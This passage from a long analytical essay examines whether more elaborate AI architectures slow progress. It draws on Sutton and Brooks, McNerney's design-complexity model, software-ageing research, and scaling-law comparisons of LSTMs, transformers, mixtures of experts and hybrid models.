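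The team also tried a hybrid, with a convolutional network feeding a transformer. It did slightly better than the pure transformer on small compute budgets. The difference vanished for larger models, so the convolutional network's built-in knowledge neither helped nor hurt at that scale.

A hypothetical calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose convolution is worth 10 million extra training images, whatever the size of the real dataset. With 1 million real images, a convolutional network performs as if it had 11 million, an elevenfold advantage. With 300 million, it performs as if it had 310 million, an advantage of about 3%. The built-in assumption supplies something the other network eventually learns for itself, and it never limits how well the convolutional network can perform. This is closer to Kokotajlo's position that fiddly designs help a little than to Harris's claim that they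 do worse. Later retuning of convolutional networks has also narrowed their gap with the best-performing networks.

### Brooks's reply to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which opens with the example of convolution. He thought that making a network learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture would increase the computation needed by "many orders of magnitude". He also argues that machine learning still depends on human ingenuity. Instead of writing knowledge into a program, people now choose the network, design the training procedure and label huge datasets. He wants researchers to count everything a solution requires, including people, money and electricity.

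The Vision Transformer contradicted his prediction about computing cost, at least at large scale, though it needed a vast labelled dataset, which is the kind of hidden human work he had in mind. His point about ingenuity is correct but weakens Sutton's argument less than it seems to. Sutton objects to building in what people have discovered about space, objects or chess, not to people designing methods. He wants them to build in "only the meta-methods" that let a system make such discoveries itself. Convolution is hard to classify under this distinction because it is both a learning method and an assumption about space.

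The first commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right, because learned filters had beaten hand-designed ones in vision, but researchers still needed better ways to build knowledge into a network's structure. In the commenter's view, that knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Convolution has mostly met this standard, though the symmetric Go filters did not in large networks.

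Brooks's argument is stronger where compute cannot grow. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Many robots are too small to carry computers that need that much power. He also observed that chips were improving more slowly. Developers of the largest AI models have made up for this by buying more chips, but that does not help a small robot with a fixed battery. In such a robot, an assumption that saves computation may remain useful indefinitely.

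### Ceilings and forgotten failures

None of these researchers kept adding compute to a knowledge-heavy architecture and saw its performance level off while a simpler one kept improving. The Go network that imitated humans is the closest example of a plateau, but its limit came from its data. The symmetric filters show that a built-in assumption can become harmful as networks grow, which supports Harris, though no one measured the effect. In the other cases, people replaced the older designs before finding out where they would have stopped improving.

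It is also unclear whether the older designs delayed their successors. AlphaGo Zero came two years after AlphaGo and reused its central idea of guiding a tree search with neural networks. If DeepMind had started with the simpler design, it might have succeeded sooner or not at all.

The larger problem is that Sutton chose fields in which a general method eventually won. His list would look the same whether such methods had succeeded in 10 attempts out of 12 or 10 out of 200. Researchers rarely write up simple designs that failed, but Go has a record of one. Silver and colleagues mention RLGO, an earlier program that learned from self-play using only the possible 3-by-3 patterns of stones. It reached a weak amateur level, as did NeuroGo, a self-play program with a good deal of Go knowledge in its architecture. Programs that combined tree search with substantial human expertise played at a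 strong amateur level, so results at that stage favored human expertise.

Sutton can answer that RLGO's method needed more compute and a better network, and later history supports him. But the same answer could be given for any simple design that has failed so far. He sets no deadline for such a design to succeed, and by his own account Go took 20 years longer than chess.

Experiments that report which methods did worse, as well as which did better, are more useful here than histories. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two relevant studies. One found that 20 years of papers from CVPR, a major computer vision conference, strongly adhered to Sutton's principles, which mainly shows what researchers chose to work on. The other compared methods for training reinforcement learning systems across a variety of tasks and found that general techniques for stabilising training did significantly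 better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The second study is a fairer test, but it compares training methods, so it doesn't settle the question about architecture.

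## Interdependent parts: does a complex design become harder to improve?

An architecture that contains no mistaken assumptions can still be hard to improve if changing one part means adjusting others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models this idea mathematically to explain why technologies such as solar cells and transistors get cheaper at different rates. The paper does not discuss AI, but it contains the most exact statement of the idea available.

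### Why linked parts improve slowly

In the model, a technology has n components, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. A component can be a part or a step in a process. For example, the step "move a box across a room" might be done at first by a forklift and later by a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the costs of the components that depend on it. In the simplest version, every change affects d components, including the one the engineer set out to change, so d = 1 means the components are independent.

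The simulation improves a design by random trial and error. At each attempt, the simulation picks a component at random, finds the cluster of d components it affects, and draws a new random cost between 0 and 1 for each of them. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the simulation keeps them all, and otherwise it rejects them all. A much cheaper version of one component is therefore rejected if the other costs in the cluster rise by at least as much as it saves.

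If a design has one independent component and each attempt to improve it picks a new cost at random between 0 and 1, with all costs equally likely, a component that costs 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of improving at each attempt, and one that costs 0.01 has a one-in-a-hundred chance. In general, the chance equals the current cost c, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. The expected fall per attempt is therefore c²/2, and a cost that falls at this rate ends up proportional to 1/t after t attempts.

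Improvement is much less likely with three linked components. If each costs 0.1, their new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 222 attempts. If each costs 0.01, the total must be less than 0.03, which happens about once in 222,000 attempts. Making the components ten times cheaper therefore makes the next improvement a thousand times rarer, compared with ten times rarer for a single component.

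McNerney and colleagues use a second number, γ, for how hard a single component is to improve. The chance that one new draw beats a small cost c is proportional to c^γ. For a cluster of d components every draw has to be low, so the chance is proportional to c^(γd). The size of a typical improvement is proportional to c, which gives

dc/dt = −K·c^(γd+1)

where K is a constant. When t is large, the solution is

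c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The table shows what this means when γ = 1.

| Components that change together (d) | Cost remaining after attempts double | Increase in attempts for a tenfold cost cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10× |
| 2 | 71% | 100× |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000× |
| 10 | 93% | 10,000,000,000× |

The row for d = 3 is close to the 80% that studies of real technologies typically report for each doubling of cumulative production. But this match shows only that γd is about 3, and a technology with independent parts that are each hard to improve (d = 1, γ = 3) would follow the same curve.

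The number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. A machine with 10,000 parts eventually improves by the same percentage per doubling as one with 10 parts, if each change affects the same number of parts in both. Extra parts only lengthen the early period before the power law sets in. If a "sophisticated" design is just one with many parts, this model therefore gives no reason to expect its long-run progress to be slow.

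To apply the model to AI, one can treat cost as the training compute needed to reach a given capability, and attempts as cumulative research effort. The exponent 1/(γd) is then r, which measures the return on research effort. With γ = 1, r is 1 for independent parts and about 0.33 for clusters of three. It stays constant as long as d does, so a design with interdependent parts improves more slowly from the start than one with independent parts, but its return on research doesn't fall over time. The return falls only if the parts become more interdependent or individually harder to improve.

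### Bottlenecks

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component can get cheaper through a change to any component that affects it, so its progress depends on the size of the smallest cluster that includes it. Suppose that changing a car's engine also means changing the gearbox, the cooling system and the mountings, a cluster of four. If changing the fuel pump affects only the pump and the engine, the engine can also improve as part of that cluster of two, so its smallest cluster has a size of 2 instead of 4. The design complexity, d*, is the largest such size for any component, and it replaces d in the formula.

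One badly entangled component can set the long-run exponent, because the others get cheaper until it accounts for nearly all the remaining cost. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven components in which the slowest had a figure of 4 and the next slowest had 2. Total cost barely changed for long periods, then dropped sharply when a rare attempt to improve the slowest component succeeded. A design with four equally slow components improved much more steadily. A few years of flat costs in a technology with one bad bottleneck are therefore weak evidence that its design has reached a limit.

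### Tests on real technologies

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, extended the model so that it predicts improvement per year instead of per attempt. They assumed that people keep combining existing technical ideas into new ones, so that the stock of ideas grows exponentially and every technology draws on it. Performance then improves exponentially too, at a yearly rate of

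A·K/d

Here K is the growth rate of ideas, which is the same for all technologies, and A reflects how much a particular technology gains from changes of scale, such as making transistors smaller. (This K is unrelated to the constant in the earlier equation.)

Basnet and Magee estimated d from patents because they knew of only one design structure matrix for a technology whose rate of improvement was also known. Such a matrix, a grid that records which components affect which, is the obvious way to measure d, but making one requires expensive interviews with engineers. For each of 27 technologies, they took the 100 most-cited patents and counted six words that tend to signal a conflict between parts: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". These words appeared most often in patents for aircraft and electric power transmission, and least often in those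 for CT scanners and superconductors.

The 27 technologies improved by between 3% and 65% a year, and those whose patents used the words less often tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was +0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random selections of 14 technologies, and the correlation stayed between 0.41 and 0.81. No single technology seems to be responsible for the result, though the selections overlap heavily and so aren't 20 independent tests.

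I would expect words such as "disadvantage" and "overcome" to be common in patents for anything that is hard to improve, whatever the reason.

The word count may therefore partly measure the difficulty of single components (γ) rather than the links between them (d). The result is some support for the model, but it is one indirect test.

Basnet and Magee also draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney's explanation of why some technologies are easier to divide into independent parts. Computer chips process information at very low power, so their designers can electrically isolate one part from the next. High-power machines work efficiently only if their parts match one another, and their side effects can be as powerful as their intended effects. Designers also give one part several functions when weight is limited. By this reasoning, software should be among the easiest things to divide.

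### Machine learning and ageing software

Machine learning loses some of that advantage. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to describe how such systems become hard to maintain. Technical debt is the extra work that shortcuts in software create later. They argue that machine learning adds to it because a trained model mixes all its inputs together, so adding or altering one input may change how the model uses all the rest. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

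Sculley and colleagues' most striking example is the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different problem, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Another team later builds a third model on top of the second. Each correction fits the errors of the model below it, so improving the first model can make the later ones worse. They call the result an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate harms the whole system. This closely resembles the rule in the McNerney model that rejects a better part if its cluster gets worse.

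If every part affected every other part, d would equal n, and the number of parts would matter after all. Ten fully linked parts would need ten billion times more attempts for each tenfold gain, as in the last row of the table. Machine learning has progressed much faster than that, probably because training does most of the adjusting. An engineer who replaces one layer of a network doesn't redesign the others by hand, since retraining changes all their weights together. The CACE principle also covers training settings, which engineers do have to retune, but they can often do this by using compute instead of their own time.

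Much of the technical debt that Sculley and colleagues describe is also outside the architecture. They estimate that at least 95% of the code in a mature system may be "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages, with machine-learning code making up the rest. Glue code tends to tie a system to one package and can make it impractical to test alternatives. They give examples but don't measure how much any of this slows progress. Their account is better evidence that tangled data pipelines and surrounding software slow progress than that elaborate architectures do.

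Ordinary software also gets harder to change. From the 1970s onward, Manny Lehman and his associates proposed laws of software evolution. One law, explained in *Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016), is that a program becomes more complex as people change it, unless they work to prevent this. Another, listed in *Variability and Evolution in Systems of Systems* (2013), is that the average amount of effective work on a system stays constant over its life. If both hold, upkeep takes a growing share of a fixed amount of work. The result, according to *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025), is that software has less capacity to grow as its complexity rises.

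The evidence for these laws is mixed. According to *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis*, early studies mostly supported them but usually examined only a few closed-source systems at a time. *Research trends in structural software complexity* also covers projects that did not become more complex. The word "unless" makes the law about complexity hard to refute, because its defenders can credit upkeep whenever a program stays simple. The Linux operating system kernel shows how much upkeep can achieve. *A Time Series Analysis of Assertions in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that researchers have treated it as a prime example of Lehman's laws, yet its developers keep restructuring it and it keeps growing.

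Linux also came up in an exchange between Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Daniel Lemire. Hanson hypothesizes that as systems adapt to one context, they become more fragile and harder to adapt to another. Lemire objected that Linux and the Apache web server are old and heavily patched, yet modern Linux is thousands of times more flexible than the original. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* by separating a system's content, which people can easily change without changing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. (In AI, "architecture" usually has a narrower meaning.) He thinks Linux could grow so large because its core suited a stable problem. When a large system needs a different core, its developers mostly have to start again.

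Language models have so far developed much as Linux has. Developers have kept the same core, the transformer's basic block, since 2017 while changing much of what surrounds it. On Hanson's account, the models would become harder to improve only if further progress required a different core.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves made a broader argument about complexity in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They were replying to Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects accelerating technological progress to produce AI far beyond human intelligence by 2045. They argued that even human-level AI would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch, and they expected none of these by then. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their reasoning.

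They called the tendency of brain research to get harder as it advances the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that each advance reveals more to explain and forces scientists to revise their earlier understanding. They expected the brake to end one day, because the brain is finite. AI Impacts comments that the article gives too little support for its key claims to evaluate them. The brake also concerns the difficulty of a science, which is more like γ than d. Language models have since improved greatly without a detailed theory of the brain, so slower progress in neuroscience need not slow AI.

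In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) mainly argued against Allen and Greaves that the brain's design cannot contain more information than the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. He concluded that most of the brain's apparent complexity must come from repeating simpler patterns. The genome's size limits the length of the brain's description, but a short description can still specify parts that depend heavily on one another. Repetition does make improvement easier in one way, because improving the design of a repeated block improves every copy, as in a transformer.

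Nathan Lambert, a language model researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applied the complexity brake to AI itself. In *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), he pointed out that GPT-4 answered every query with one set of weights, whereas ChatGPT had come to need search, code execution and memory too. He expected each change to have a smaller effect as the number of layers grew. This is the slowdown claim applied to the harness, but he offered no measurements. He also said that developers added these tools because they improve performance.

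Lambert's 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, is about whether AI systems that help build their successors will set off runaway progress. He expects these systems to become central to research but thinks friction will keep progress "more linear than exponential". AI agents are already good at improving a single measure, such as a model's loss on test data. The best human researchers, he argues, make many ideas work together. In post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, he says over 90% of the challenge is in the last 1–3% of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that automated searches for better architectures generated excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed how he worked.

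Lambert expects diminishing returns from running more agents in parallel as well, and illustrates this with Amdahl's law. If a share p of a project can be divided among N agents, the project finishes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose 90% of the work can be divided among agents and the rest has to go through one research leader. Ten agents then finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, while 10,000 agents are only about 10 times as fast. Similar agents also tend to propose similar ideas, so many of their attempts are repeats. He also expects some remaining friction because people will still decide who gets expensive compute, though he considers this a small effect.

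Only the difficulty of making many ideas work together depends on how tightly the parts of a system are linked. The limits on parallel work and on compute would apply equally if the field used the simplest possible architecture. Lambert could therefore be right that self-improvement will be slower than some people expect, even if elaborate architectures are not a cause.

### Starting over, modules and coding agents

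The McNerney model keeps the network of links fixed, but AI researchers sometimes replace a whole design. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that the rate of improvement should change whenever d* does. This could make a large difference. With γ = 1, and ignoring the early period, a design with d = 3 takes about a million attempts to cut its cost a hundredfold. A new design with d = 1 that started from the original cost would catch up in about 100 attempts. If the new design also had d = 3, it would need about a million attempts, unless ideas carried over from the old one. Ideas often carry over in AI. For example, DeepMind used residual networks from image recognition in AlphaGo Zero.

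Assuming random trial and error is also pessimistic about research. McNerney and colleagues expect an intelligent designer to do better by drawing on science and past designs. Neural network training shows how much information can help. Replacing a billion linked weights with random values would almost never improve a network, but training improves the weights together because it calculates which way to move each one. Researchers have no equivalent calculation for most choices of architecture, although they can use theory and small experiments to rule out many bad ones.

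Modular design reduces the problem by lowering d. In *More than death, fear decay* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that owners can keep most cars and buildings going indefinitely by replacing the parts that decay. The transformer is also fairly modular, but its parts are not fully independent, since combined improvements tend to yield less than the product of their separate gains. The computer scientist John Regehr notes on his blog that dividing up and restructuring old code makes a fix less likely to break something else, but is expensive. Because of the bottleneck rule, making most of a system modular will not raise its long-run rate of improvement if the most entangled component stays the same.

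AI coding agents could make this upkeep much easier, but early evidence suggests they make it harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examined open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up at first, but the gain vanished after two months, while the code became more complex than the extra output alone could explain. Complexity is probably not the only reason the gain vanished, because the researchers estimate that it would have had to rise about threefold to cancel the gain, which they consider unlikely.

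*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that more autonomous agents brought lasting gains in speed only to projects that had not used AI coding tools before. Complexity rose whether or not a project had used such tools before. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes another study, in which developers who used Cursor were 19% less productive although they believed it had helped them. All these results come from tools available in 2025 or earlier, and coding agents have improved a great deal since. Lambert wrote in 2026 that they were already doing complex infrastructure work much faster than people could.

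In the McNerney model, agents would speed up progress by making attempts cheaper and slow it by adding links between parts. With γ = 1, cutting costs a hundredfold takes a million times as many attempts if d = 3 and 100 million times as many if d = 4. Agents that made attempts 100 times cheaper but raised d from 3 to 4 would therefore make that hundredfold cut no cheaper to achieve, and any further cut would cost more than before. If they used some of their time to remove links instead, cheaper attempts and fewer links would both speed up progress.

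## Scaling laws: does architecture change how fast models improve with compute?

One version of the slowdown claim is that more sophisticated architectures have smaller scaling exponents, so they gain less from added compute. Researchers have tested this by training different architectures at many sizes and comparing how steeply their losses fall as compute increases.

### How a difference in exponents adds up

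Suppose an old design follows L = E + A·C^(−α) and a new one follows L = E + A′·C^(−α′), with the same floor E. A laboratory trains the new design with compute C. To reach the same loss, the old design needs an amount of compute C_old that satisfies

A·C_old^(−α) = A′·C^(−α′)

Solving for C_old gives (A/A′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α). Dividing that by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A/A′)^(1/α) · C^(α′/α − 1)

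The gain is proportional to C^(α′/α − 1), where C is the new design's budget. If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. The table in the opening section used the old design's budget instead, which makes the power 1 − α/α′.

For example, let α = 0.08 and α′ = 0.10. The power is then 0.25, so 10,000 times more compute makes the gain 10 times larger. A design that cuts the compute needed threefold today would cut it thirtyfold at the larger scale. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, reaching that scale takes about six and a half years, and the gain rises by about 42% a year with no further invention. The reducible loss falls by about 13% a year instead of 11%.

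Lowering the exponent from 0.10 to 0.08 has the opposite effect. The efficiency gain is then proportional to compute raised to the power −0.2, so 10,000 times more compute cuts the gain by a factor of 6.3. A design that starts 6.3 times more efficient than its predecessor would lose its whole lead over that range, and annual progress would slow from 13% to 11%. Elaborate designs would show this pattern if the slowdown claim were true.

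### Early studies

Early results suggested that architecture hardly affects the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and a machine translation study by Bansal and colleagues (2022), which both reported little change in exponents across architectures or optimizers (the rules that update a model's weights). According to *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's width and depth had very little effect on its loss. But a deep transformer and a wide one are the same architecture in different proportions, so that result is weak evidence about how a different design would scale.

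An early exception came from speech, where Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformer acoustic models improved more steeply with scale than LSTM ones, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

Tay and colleagues then compared ten architectures directly. They trained more than 100 models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text. The table shows the loss of five designs at three sizes, from about 20 million parameters ("tiny") to 2–3 billion ("XL"). The slope measures how much a design's loss improved as its computation grew, so a higher slope is better. It comes from a different kind of fit than α, so the two can't be compared.

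| Design | Loss, tiny | Loss, base | Loss, XL | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.49 | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated units | 2.35 | 1.71 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 1.79 | 1.55 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 1.95 | 1.75 | 0.32 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.23 | not trained | 0.25 |

The plain transformer had the steepest slope, though not the lowest loss at every size. The Evolved Transformer, a combination of convolution and attention found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss at the smallest size. At the largest, its loss was 0.06 higher, despite using about 12% more computation per pass. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it led by 0.2 points at the smallest size but trailed by 3.2 at the largest. The gated version, which lets one set of values scale another up or down inside each small network,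 had a clear lead at the smallest size but was level with the plain transformer at the largest.

Lightweight convolution restricts each position to its neighbours, which is a strong built-in assumption about language. It was 0.03 behind the plain transformer at the smallest size and 0.26 at the largest. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose compute grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. It was behind from the start and improved slowly.

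The worst failure was ALBERT, a transformer that uses the same weights in every layer. As it grew, its loss improved from 2.36 to 2.20, but its average score on the GLUE language tests fell from 73.7 to 62.9. Measuring only loss would not have revealed this decline. Tay and colleagues caution that their version also shared weights between the half that reads the input and the half that writes the output, which may partly explain the result.

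Several of these designs look like what Harris described, but the comparison favored the plain transformer. Every model trained for the same number of steps, with the same optimizer, under a recipe that closely followed earlier work on T5, a plain transformer. A design that needed different settings at large sizes would have appeared to scale badly. For example, the Switch Transformer, the study's mixture of experts, had a slope of only 0.23, but Tay and colleagues warn that they scaled up its largest version poorly. The next size down had a lower loss than the plain transformer of the same size class (1.56 against 1.61) and used about a third less computation per pass.

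### From the LSTM to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form, and a single-layer LSTM. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) separately for each design, trying eight rates at 11 widths and using the results to set the rate for every model. A two-layer LSTM did worse at every size they tested and had a smaller exponent.

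They subtracted a floor of 1.9, then fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The largest runs used somewhat more than 10^17 FLOP.

| Design | Exponent (α) | Constant (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The LSTM's lower constant would give it an advantage over the modern transformer only below about 10^13 FLOP, far less compute than any of the training runs used. By the formula above, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its gain over the LSTM by about 2.4. The measured gain was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The extrapolated gain is about 77-fold at the compute of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer.

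The modern and retro transformers have almost the same exponent. A difference of 0.004, if real, would raise the modern design's gain by only about half over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. The modern transformer includes gated units but did not show the shallower slope that Tay and colleagues measured for them.

Gundlach and colleagues also measured components one at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Normalization keeps the numbers inside the network at a steady scale, and moving this step to before each attention layer cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and gated units by a factor of 1.17. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives a predicted total of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9.

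They suggest that putting one old component into a modern design does extra damage, much as a Model T engine would run badly in a modern car. If so, the parts of a transformer depend on each other more than its tidy layout suggests. But this interdependence has not visibly reduced the scaling exponent.

### Extrapolating to 2023

Using these curves, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP was 3,360 times more efficient than training an LSTM would have been. Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7, and improvements whose gains do not depend on scale account for about 2.6.

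Because these factors multiply, the researchers use logarithms to calculate each one's share of the total progress. By this measure, the new architecture and the new advice on data together account for 88%, and the architecture alone for 72%. They estimate that total progress at 10^16 FLOP may have been only about 20-fold.

The change in advice is the switch from Kaplan's recommendations to those of Hoffmann and colleagues, which researchers call Chinchilla scaling. It isn't a change of architecture, but it shows that an improvement can depend on scale without changing an exponent. Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla law,

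L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

as the truth, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They then calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan. Their formula gives a waste factor of about 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.2 at 10^20, 3.4 at 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. A laboratory working at the scale of Kaplan's experiments would have seen almost no benefit from the correction. Gundlach and colleagues don't know how many developers actually followed either recipe, so the 3.7 is what the change could have been worth, not a measurement of what happened.

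Some articles give a much larger total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites the paper for a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 and a 91-fold advantage for the transformer in 2017. Both figures come from an earlier version of the paper. The first is also easy to confuse with the 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues estimated by a different method.

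The main weakness of the 3,360-fold estimate is how far it extrapolates. The 2023 compute budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than those in the experiments, so a small error in an exponent can change the estimate greatly. The exponents of the LSTM and the modern transformer differ by 0.026. When the researchers made this gap 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in both cases.

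The curves fit the data closely, so the larger risk is that better tuning would change them. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. In these experiments, the LSTM's error signal also reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128. This may have made the LSTM look worse. But 128 tokens is very short for a transformer, whose ability to look far back should matter more in longer texts.

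### Mixture of experts

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a mixture of experts gives a constant twofold gain, but other experiments suggest that the gain increases with compute.

The most detailed measurements come from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They kept the arithmetic per token constant and varied the total number of experts, so that the share of experts active for each token ranged from 100% down to 0.8%. The smallest share gave the lowest loss at every compute budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At every share, the gain over a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, grew with the budget.

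At an active share of 3.1%, their fitted formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26%. In the derivation above, this means the mixture of experts has an exponent roughly a tenth larger than the dense model's. This effect is much weaker than that of switching from LSTMs to transformers, but it compounds as compute grows. The formula gives a gain of about 4.5-fold at 10^20 FLOP and just over 7-fold at 10^22.

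The 10^22 figure was an extrapolation, which Tian and colleagues checked by training one pair of models on a trillion tokens each. The mixture of experts, with 0.85 billion active parameters, reached a slightly lower loss than the dense model, with 6.1 billion, using about a seventh of the computation. This is good evidence that the gain is large at that scale, but weaker evidence that it grows with scale, because the comparison measures it at only one scale.

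Other estimates vary widely. Forethought cites a separate study, of models with many small experts, that estimated a 20-fold gain at only 10^20 FLOP. Differences in tuning may explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues found that at large scale their mixture of experts worked best with much larger batches of training text and slightly lower learning rates than dense models, so a study that used the same settings for both would underestimate one of them. FLOP counts also somewhat overstate the advantage of mixtures of experts. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a paper about an open language model, notes that a mixture of experts may achieve only 50–80% of a dense model's efficiency in actual training.

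*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for a larger exponent. In a law with separate terms for parameters and data, such as the Chinchilla law, the best division of compute between them gives an overall exponent of

α_N·α_D / (α_N + α_D)

where α_N is the exponent for parameters and α_D the one for data. With the Chinchilla values of 0.34 and 0.28, this is 0.154. Raising the data exponent to 0.31 would raise the overall exponent to 0.162. In results from another team, models with more experts made the best use of a fixed budget when they had fewer active parameters and more training data, which is what a larger data exponent would produce. Tian and colleagues saw a similar shift when they compared their mixture of experts with dense models.

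These results count against the slowdown claim if "sophisticated" means more parts or more interdependent ones. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, the best expert size depended on how evenly the gating network distributed work among the experts, but the design still gained at least as much from compute as the simpler one it replaced. The results provide little evidence about whether built-in assumptions slow progress, because a mixture of experts hardly changes those assumptions.

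### Recurrent and hybrid designs

The LSTM's small exponent may not be due to recurrence itself. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 training runs of the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, with 292 of a transformer. The team included Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and the runs used up to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, more than the 2023 budget to which Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate. The xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget.

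The xLSTM's advantage seems to come from its memory, which takes less computation than attention, so the same compute budget allows a larger model. This difference in computation grows with the length of the text. When each design used its best model size for a given budget, xLSTMs and transformers of the same size had about the same loss. The xLSTM's own developers produced these results, and they compared it with a standard dense transformer instead of a hybrid or a mixture of experts. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that recurrent designs fall behind at scale.

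Hybrids combine attention layers with layers that need less compute, so they have more kinds of parts than models that use only one of the two. *Olmo Hybrid* compared a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid, each trained at seven sizes from 60 million to a billion parameters. In the hybrid, every fourth layer used attention and the others were recurrent. All three designs used the same data and optimizer settings.

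When the researchers let each design have its own exponents, the estimates were too uncertain to tell apart. They then fitted all three designs with the same exponents, and the hybrid had a clearly lower data constant B (83.7, against 94.9 for the transformer). With the shared exponent of 0.22, and all else equal, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. This is good evidence for a constant gain, but because the fit assumes equal exponents, it cannot show whether they differ.

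The paper also projects that the hybrid's compute savings will grow with scale, but this is less certain. Combining the exponents from the free fits gives about 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.115 for the transformer, which by itself would make the savings shrink. The projected growth must therefore come from the hybrid's lower fitted loss floor, although in principle the floor should depend only on the data. At 10^22 FLOP, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The law's prediction for an existing transformer with 32 billion parameters was off by about 0.03, nearly as much as that projected difference.

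*Olmo Hybrid* gives a theoretical reason to expect architecture to change the constant but not the exponent. It treats language modelling as a large collection of separate tasks, which a model acquires as it grows and sees more data. A design that can perform more of these tasks learns more from each token. For example, predicting the result of a short program may require following several swaps between variables and then looking up an entry in a long list. Transformers have trouble with long series of swaps, and recurrent models with long lists. In small tests, a hybrid of the two handled both, even when one question combined them. On this theory, being able to do more tasks reduces the data needed by a fixed factor but does not change the exponent.

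Architectures with similar loss curves can also differ in how quickly they learn a particular skill. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a transformer with six hybrids and found almost identical curves for ordinary loss. The designs differed much more in how early they learned to use information from far back in a text. Three of the hybrids alternated full attention with layers that see only the last 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. Of these three, the design with the largest window learned long-range retrieval most slowly.

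The likely reason is that a large window already contains most of what the model needs to predict the next token, so training does little to teach the full-attention layers to look further back. A more capable component slowed the learning of another, which resembles the slowdown claim on the scale of a single training run. With enough training, however, all the hybrids reached a similar level.

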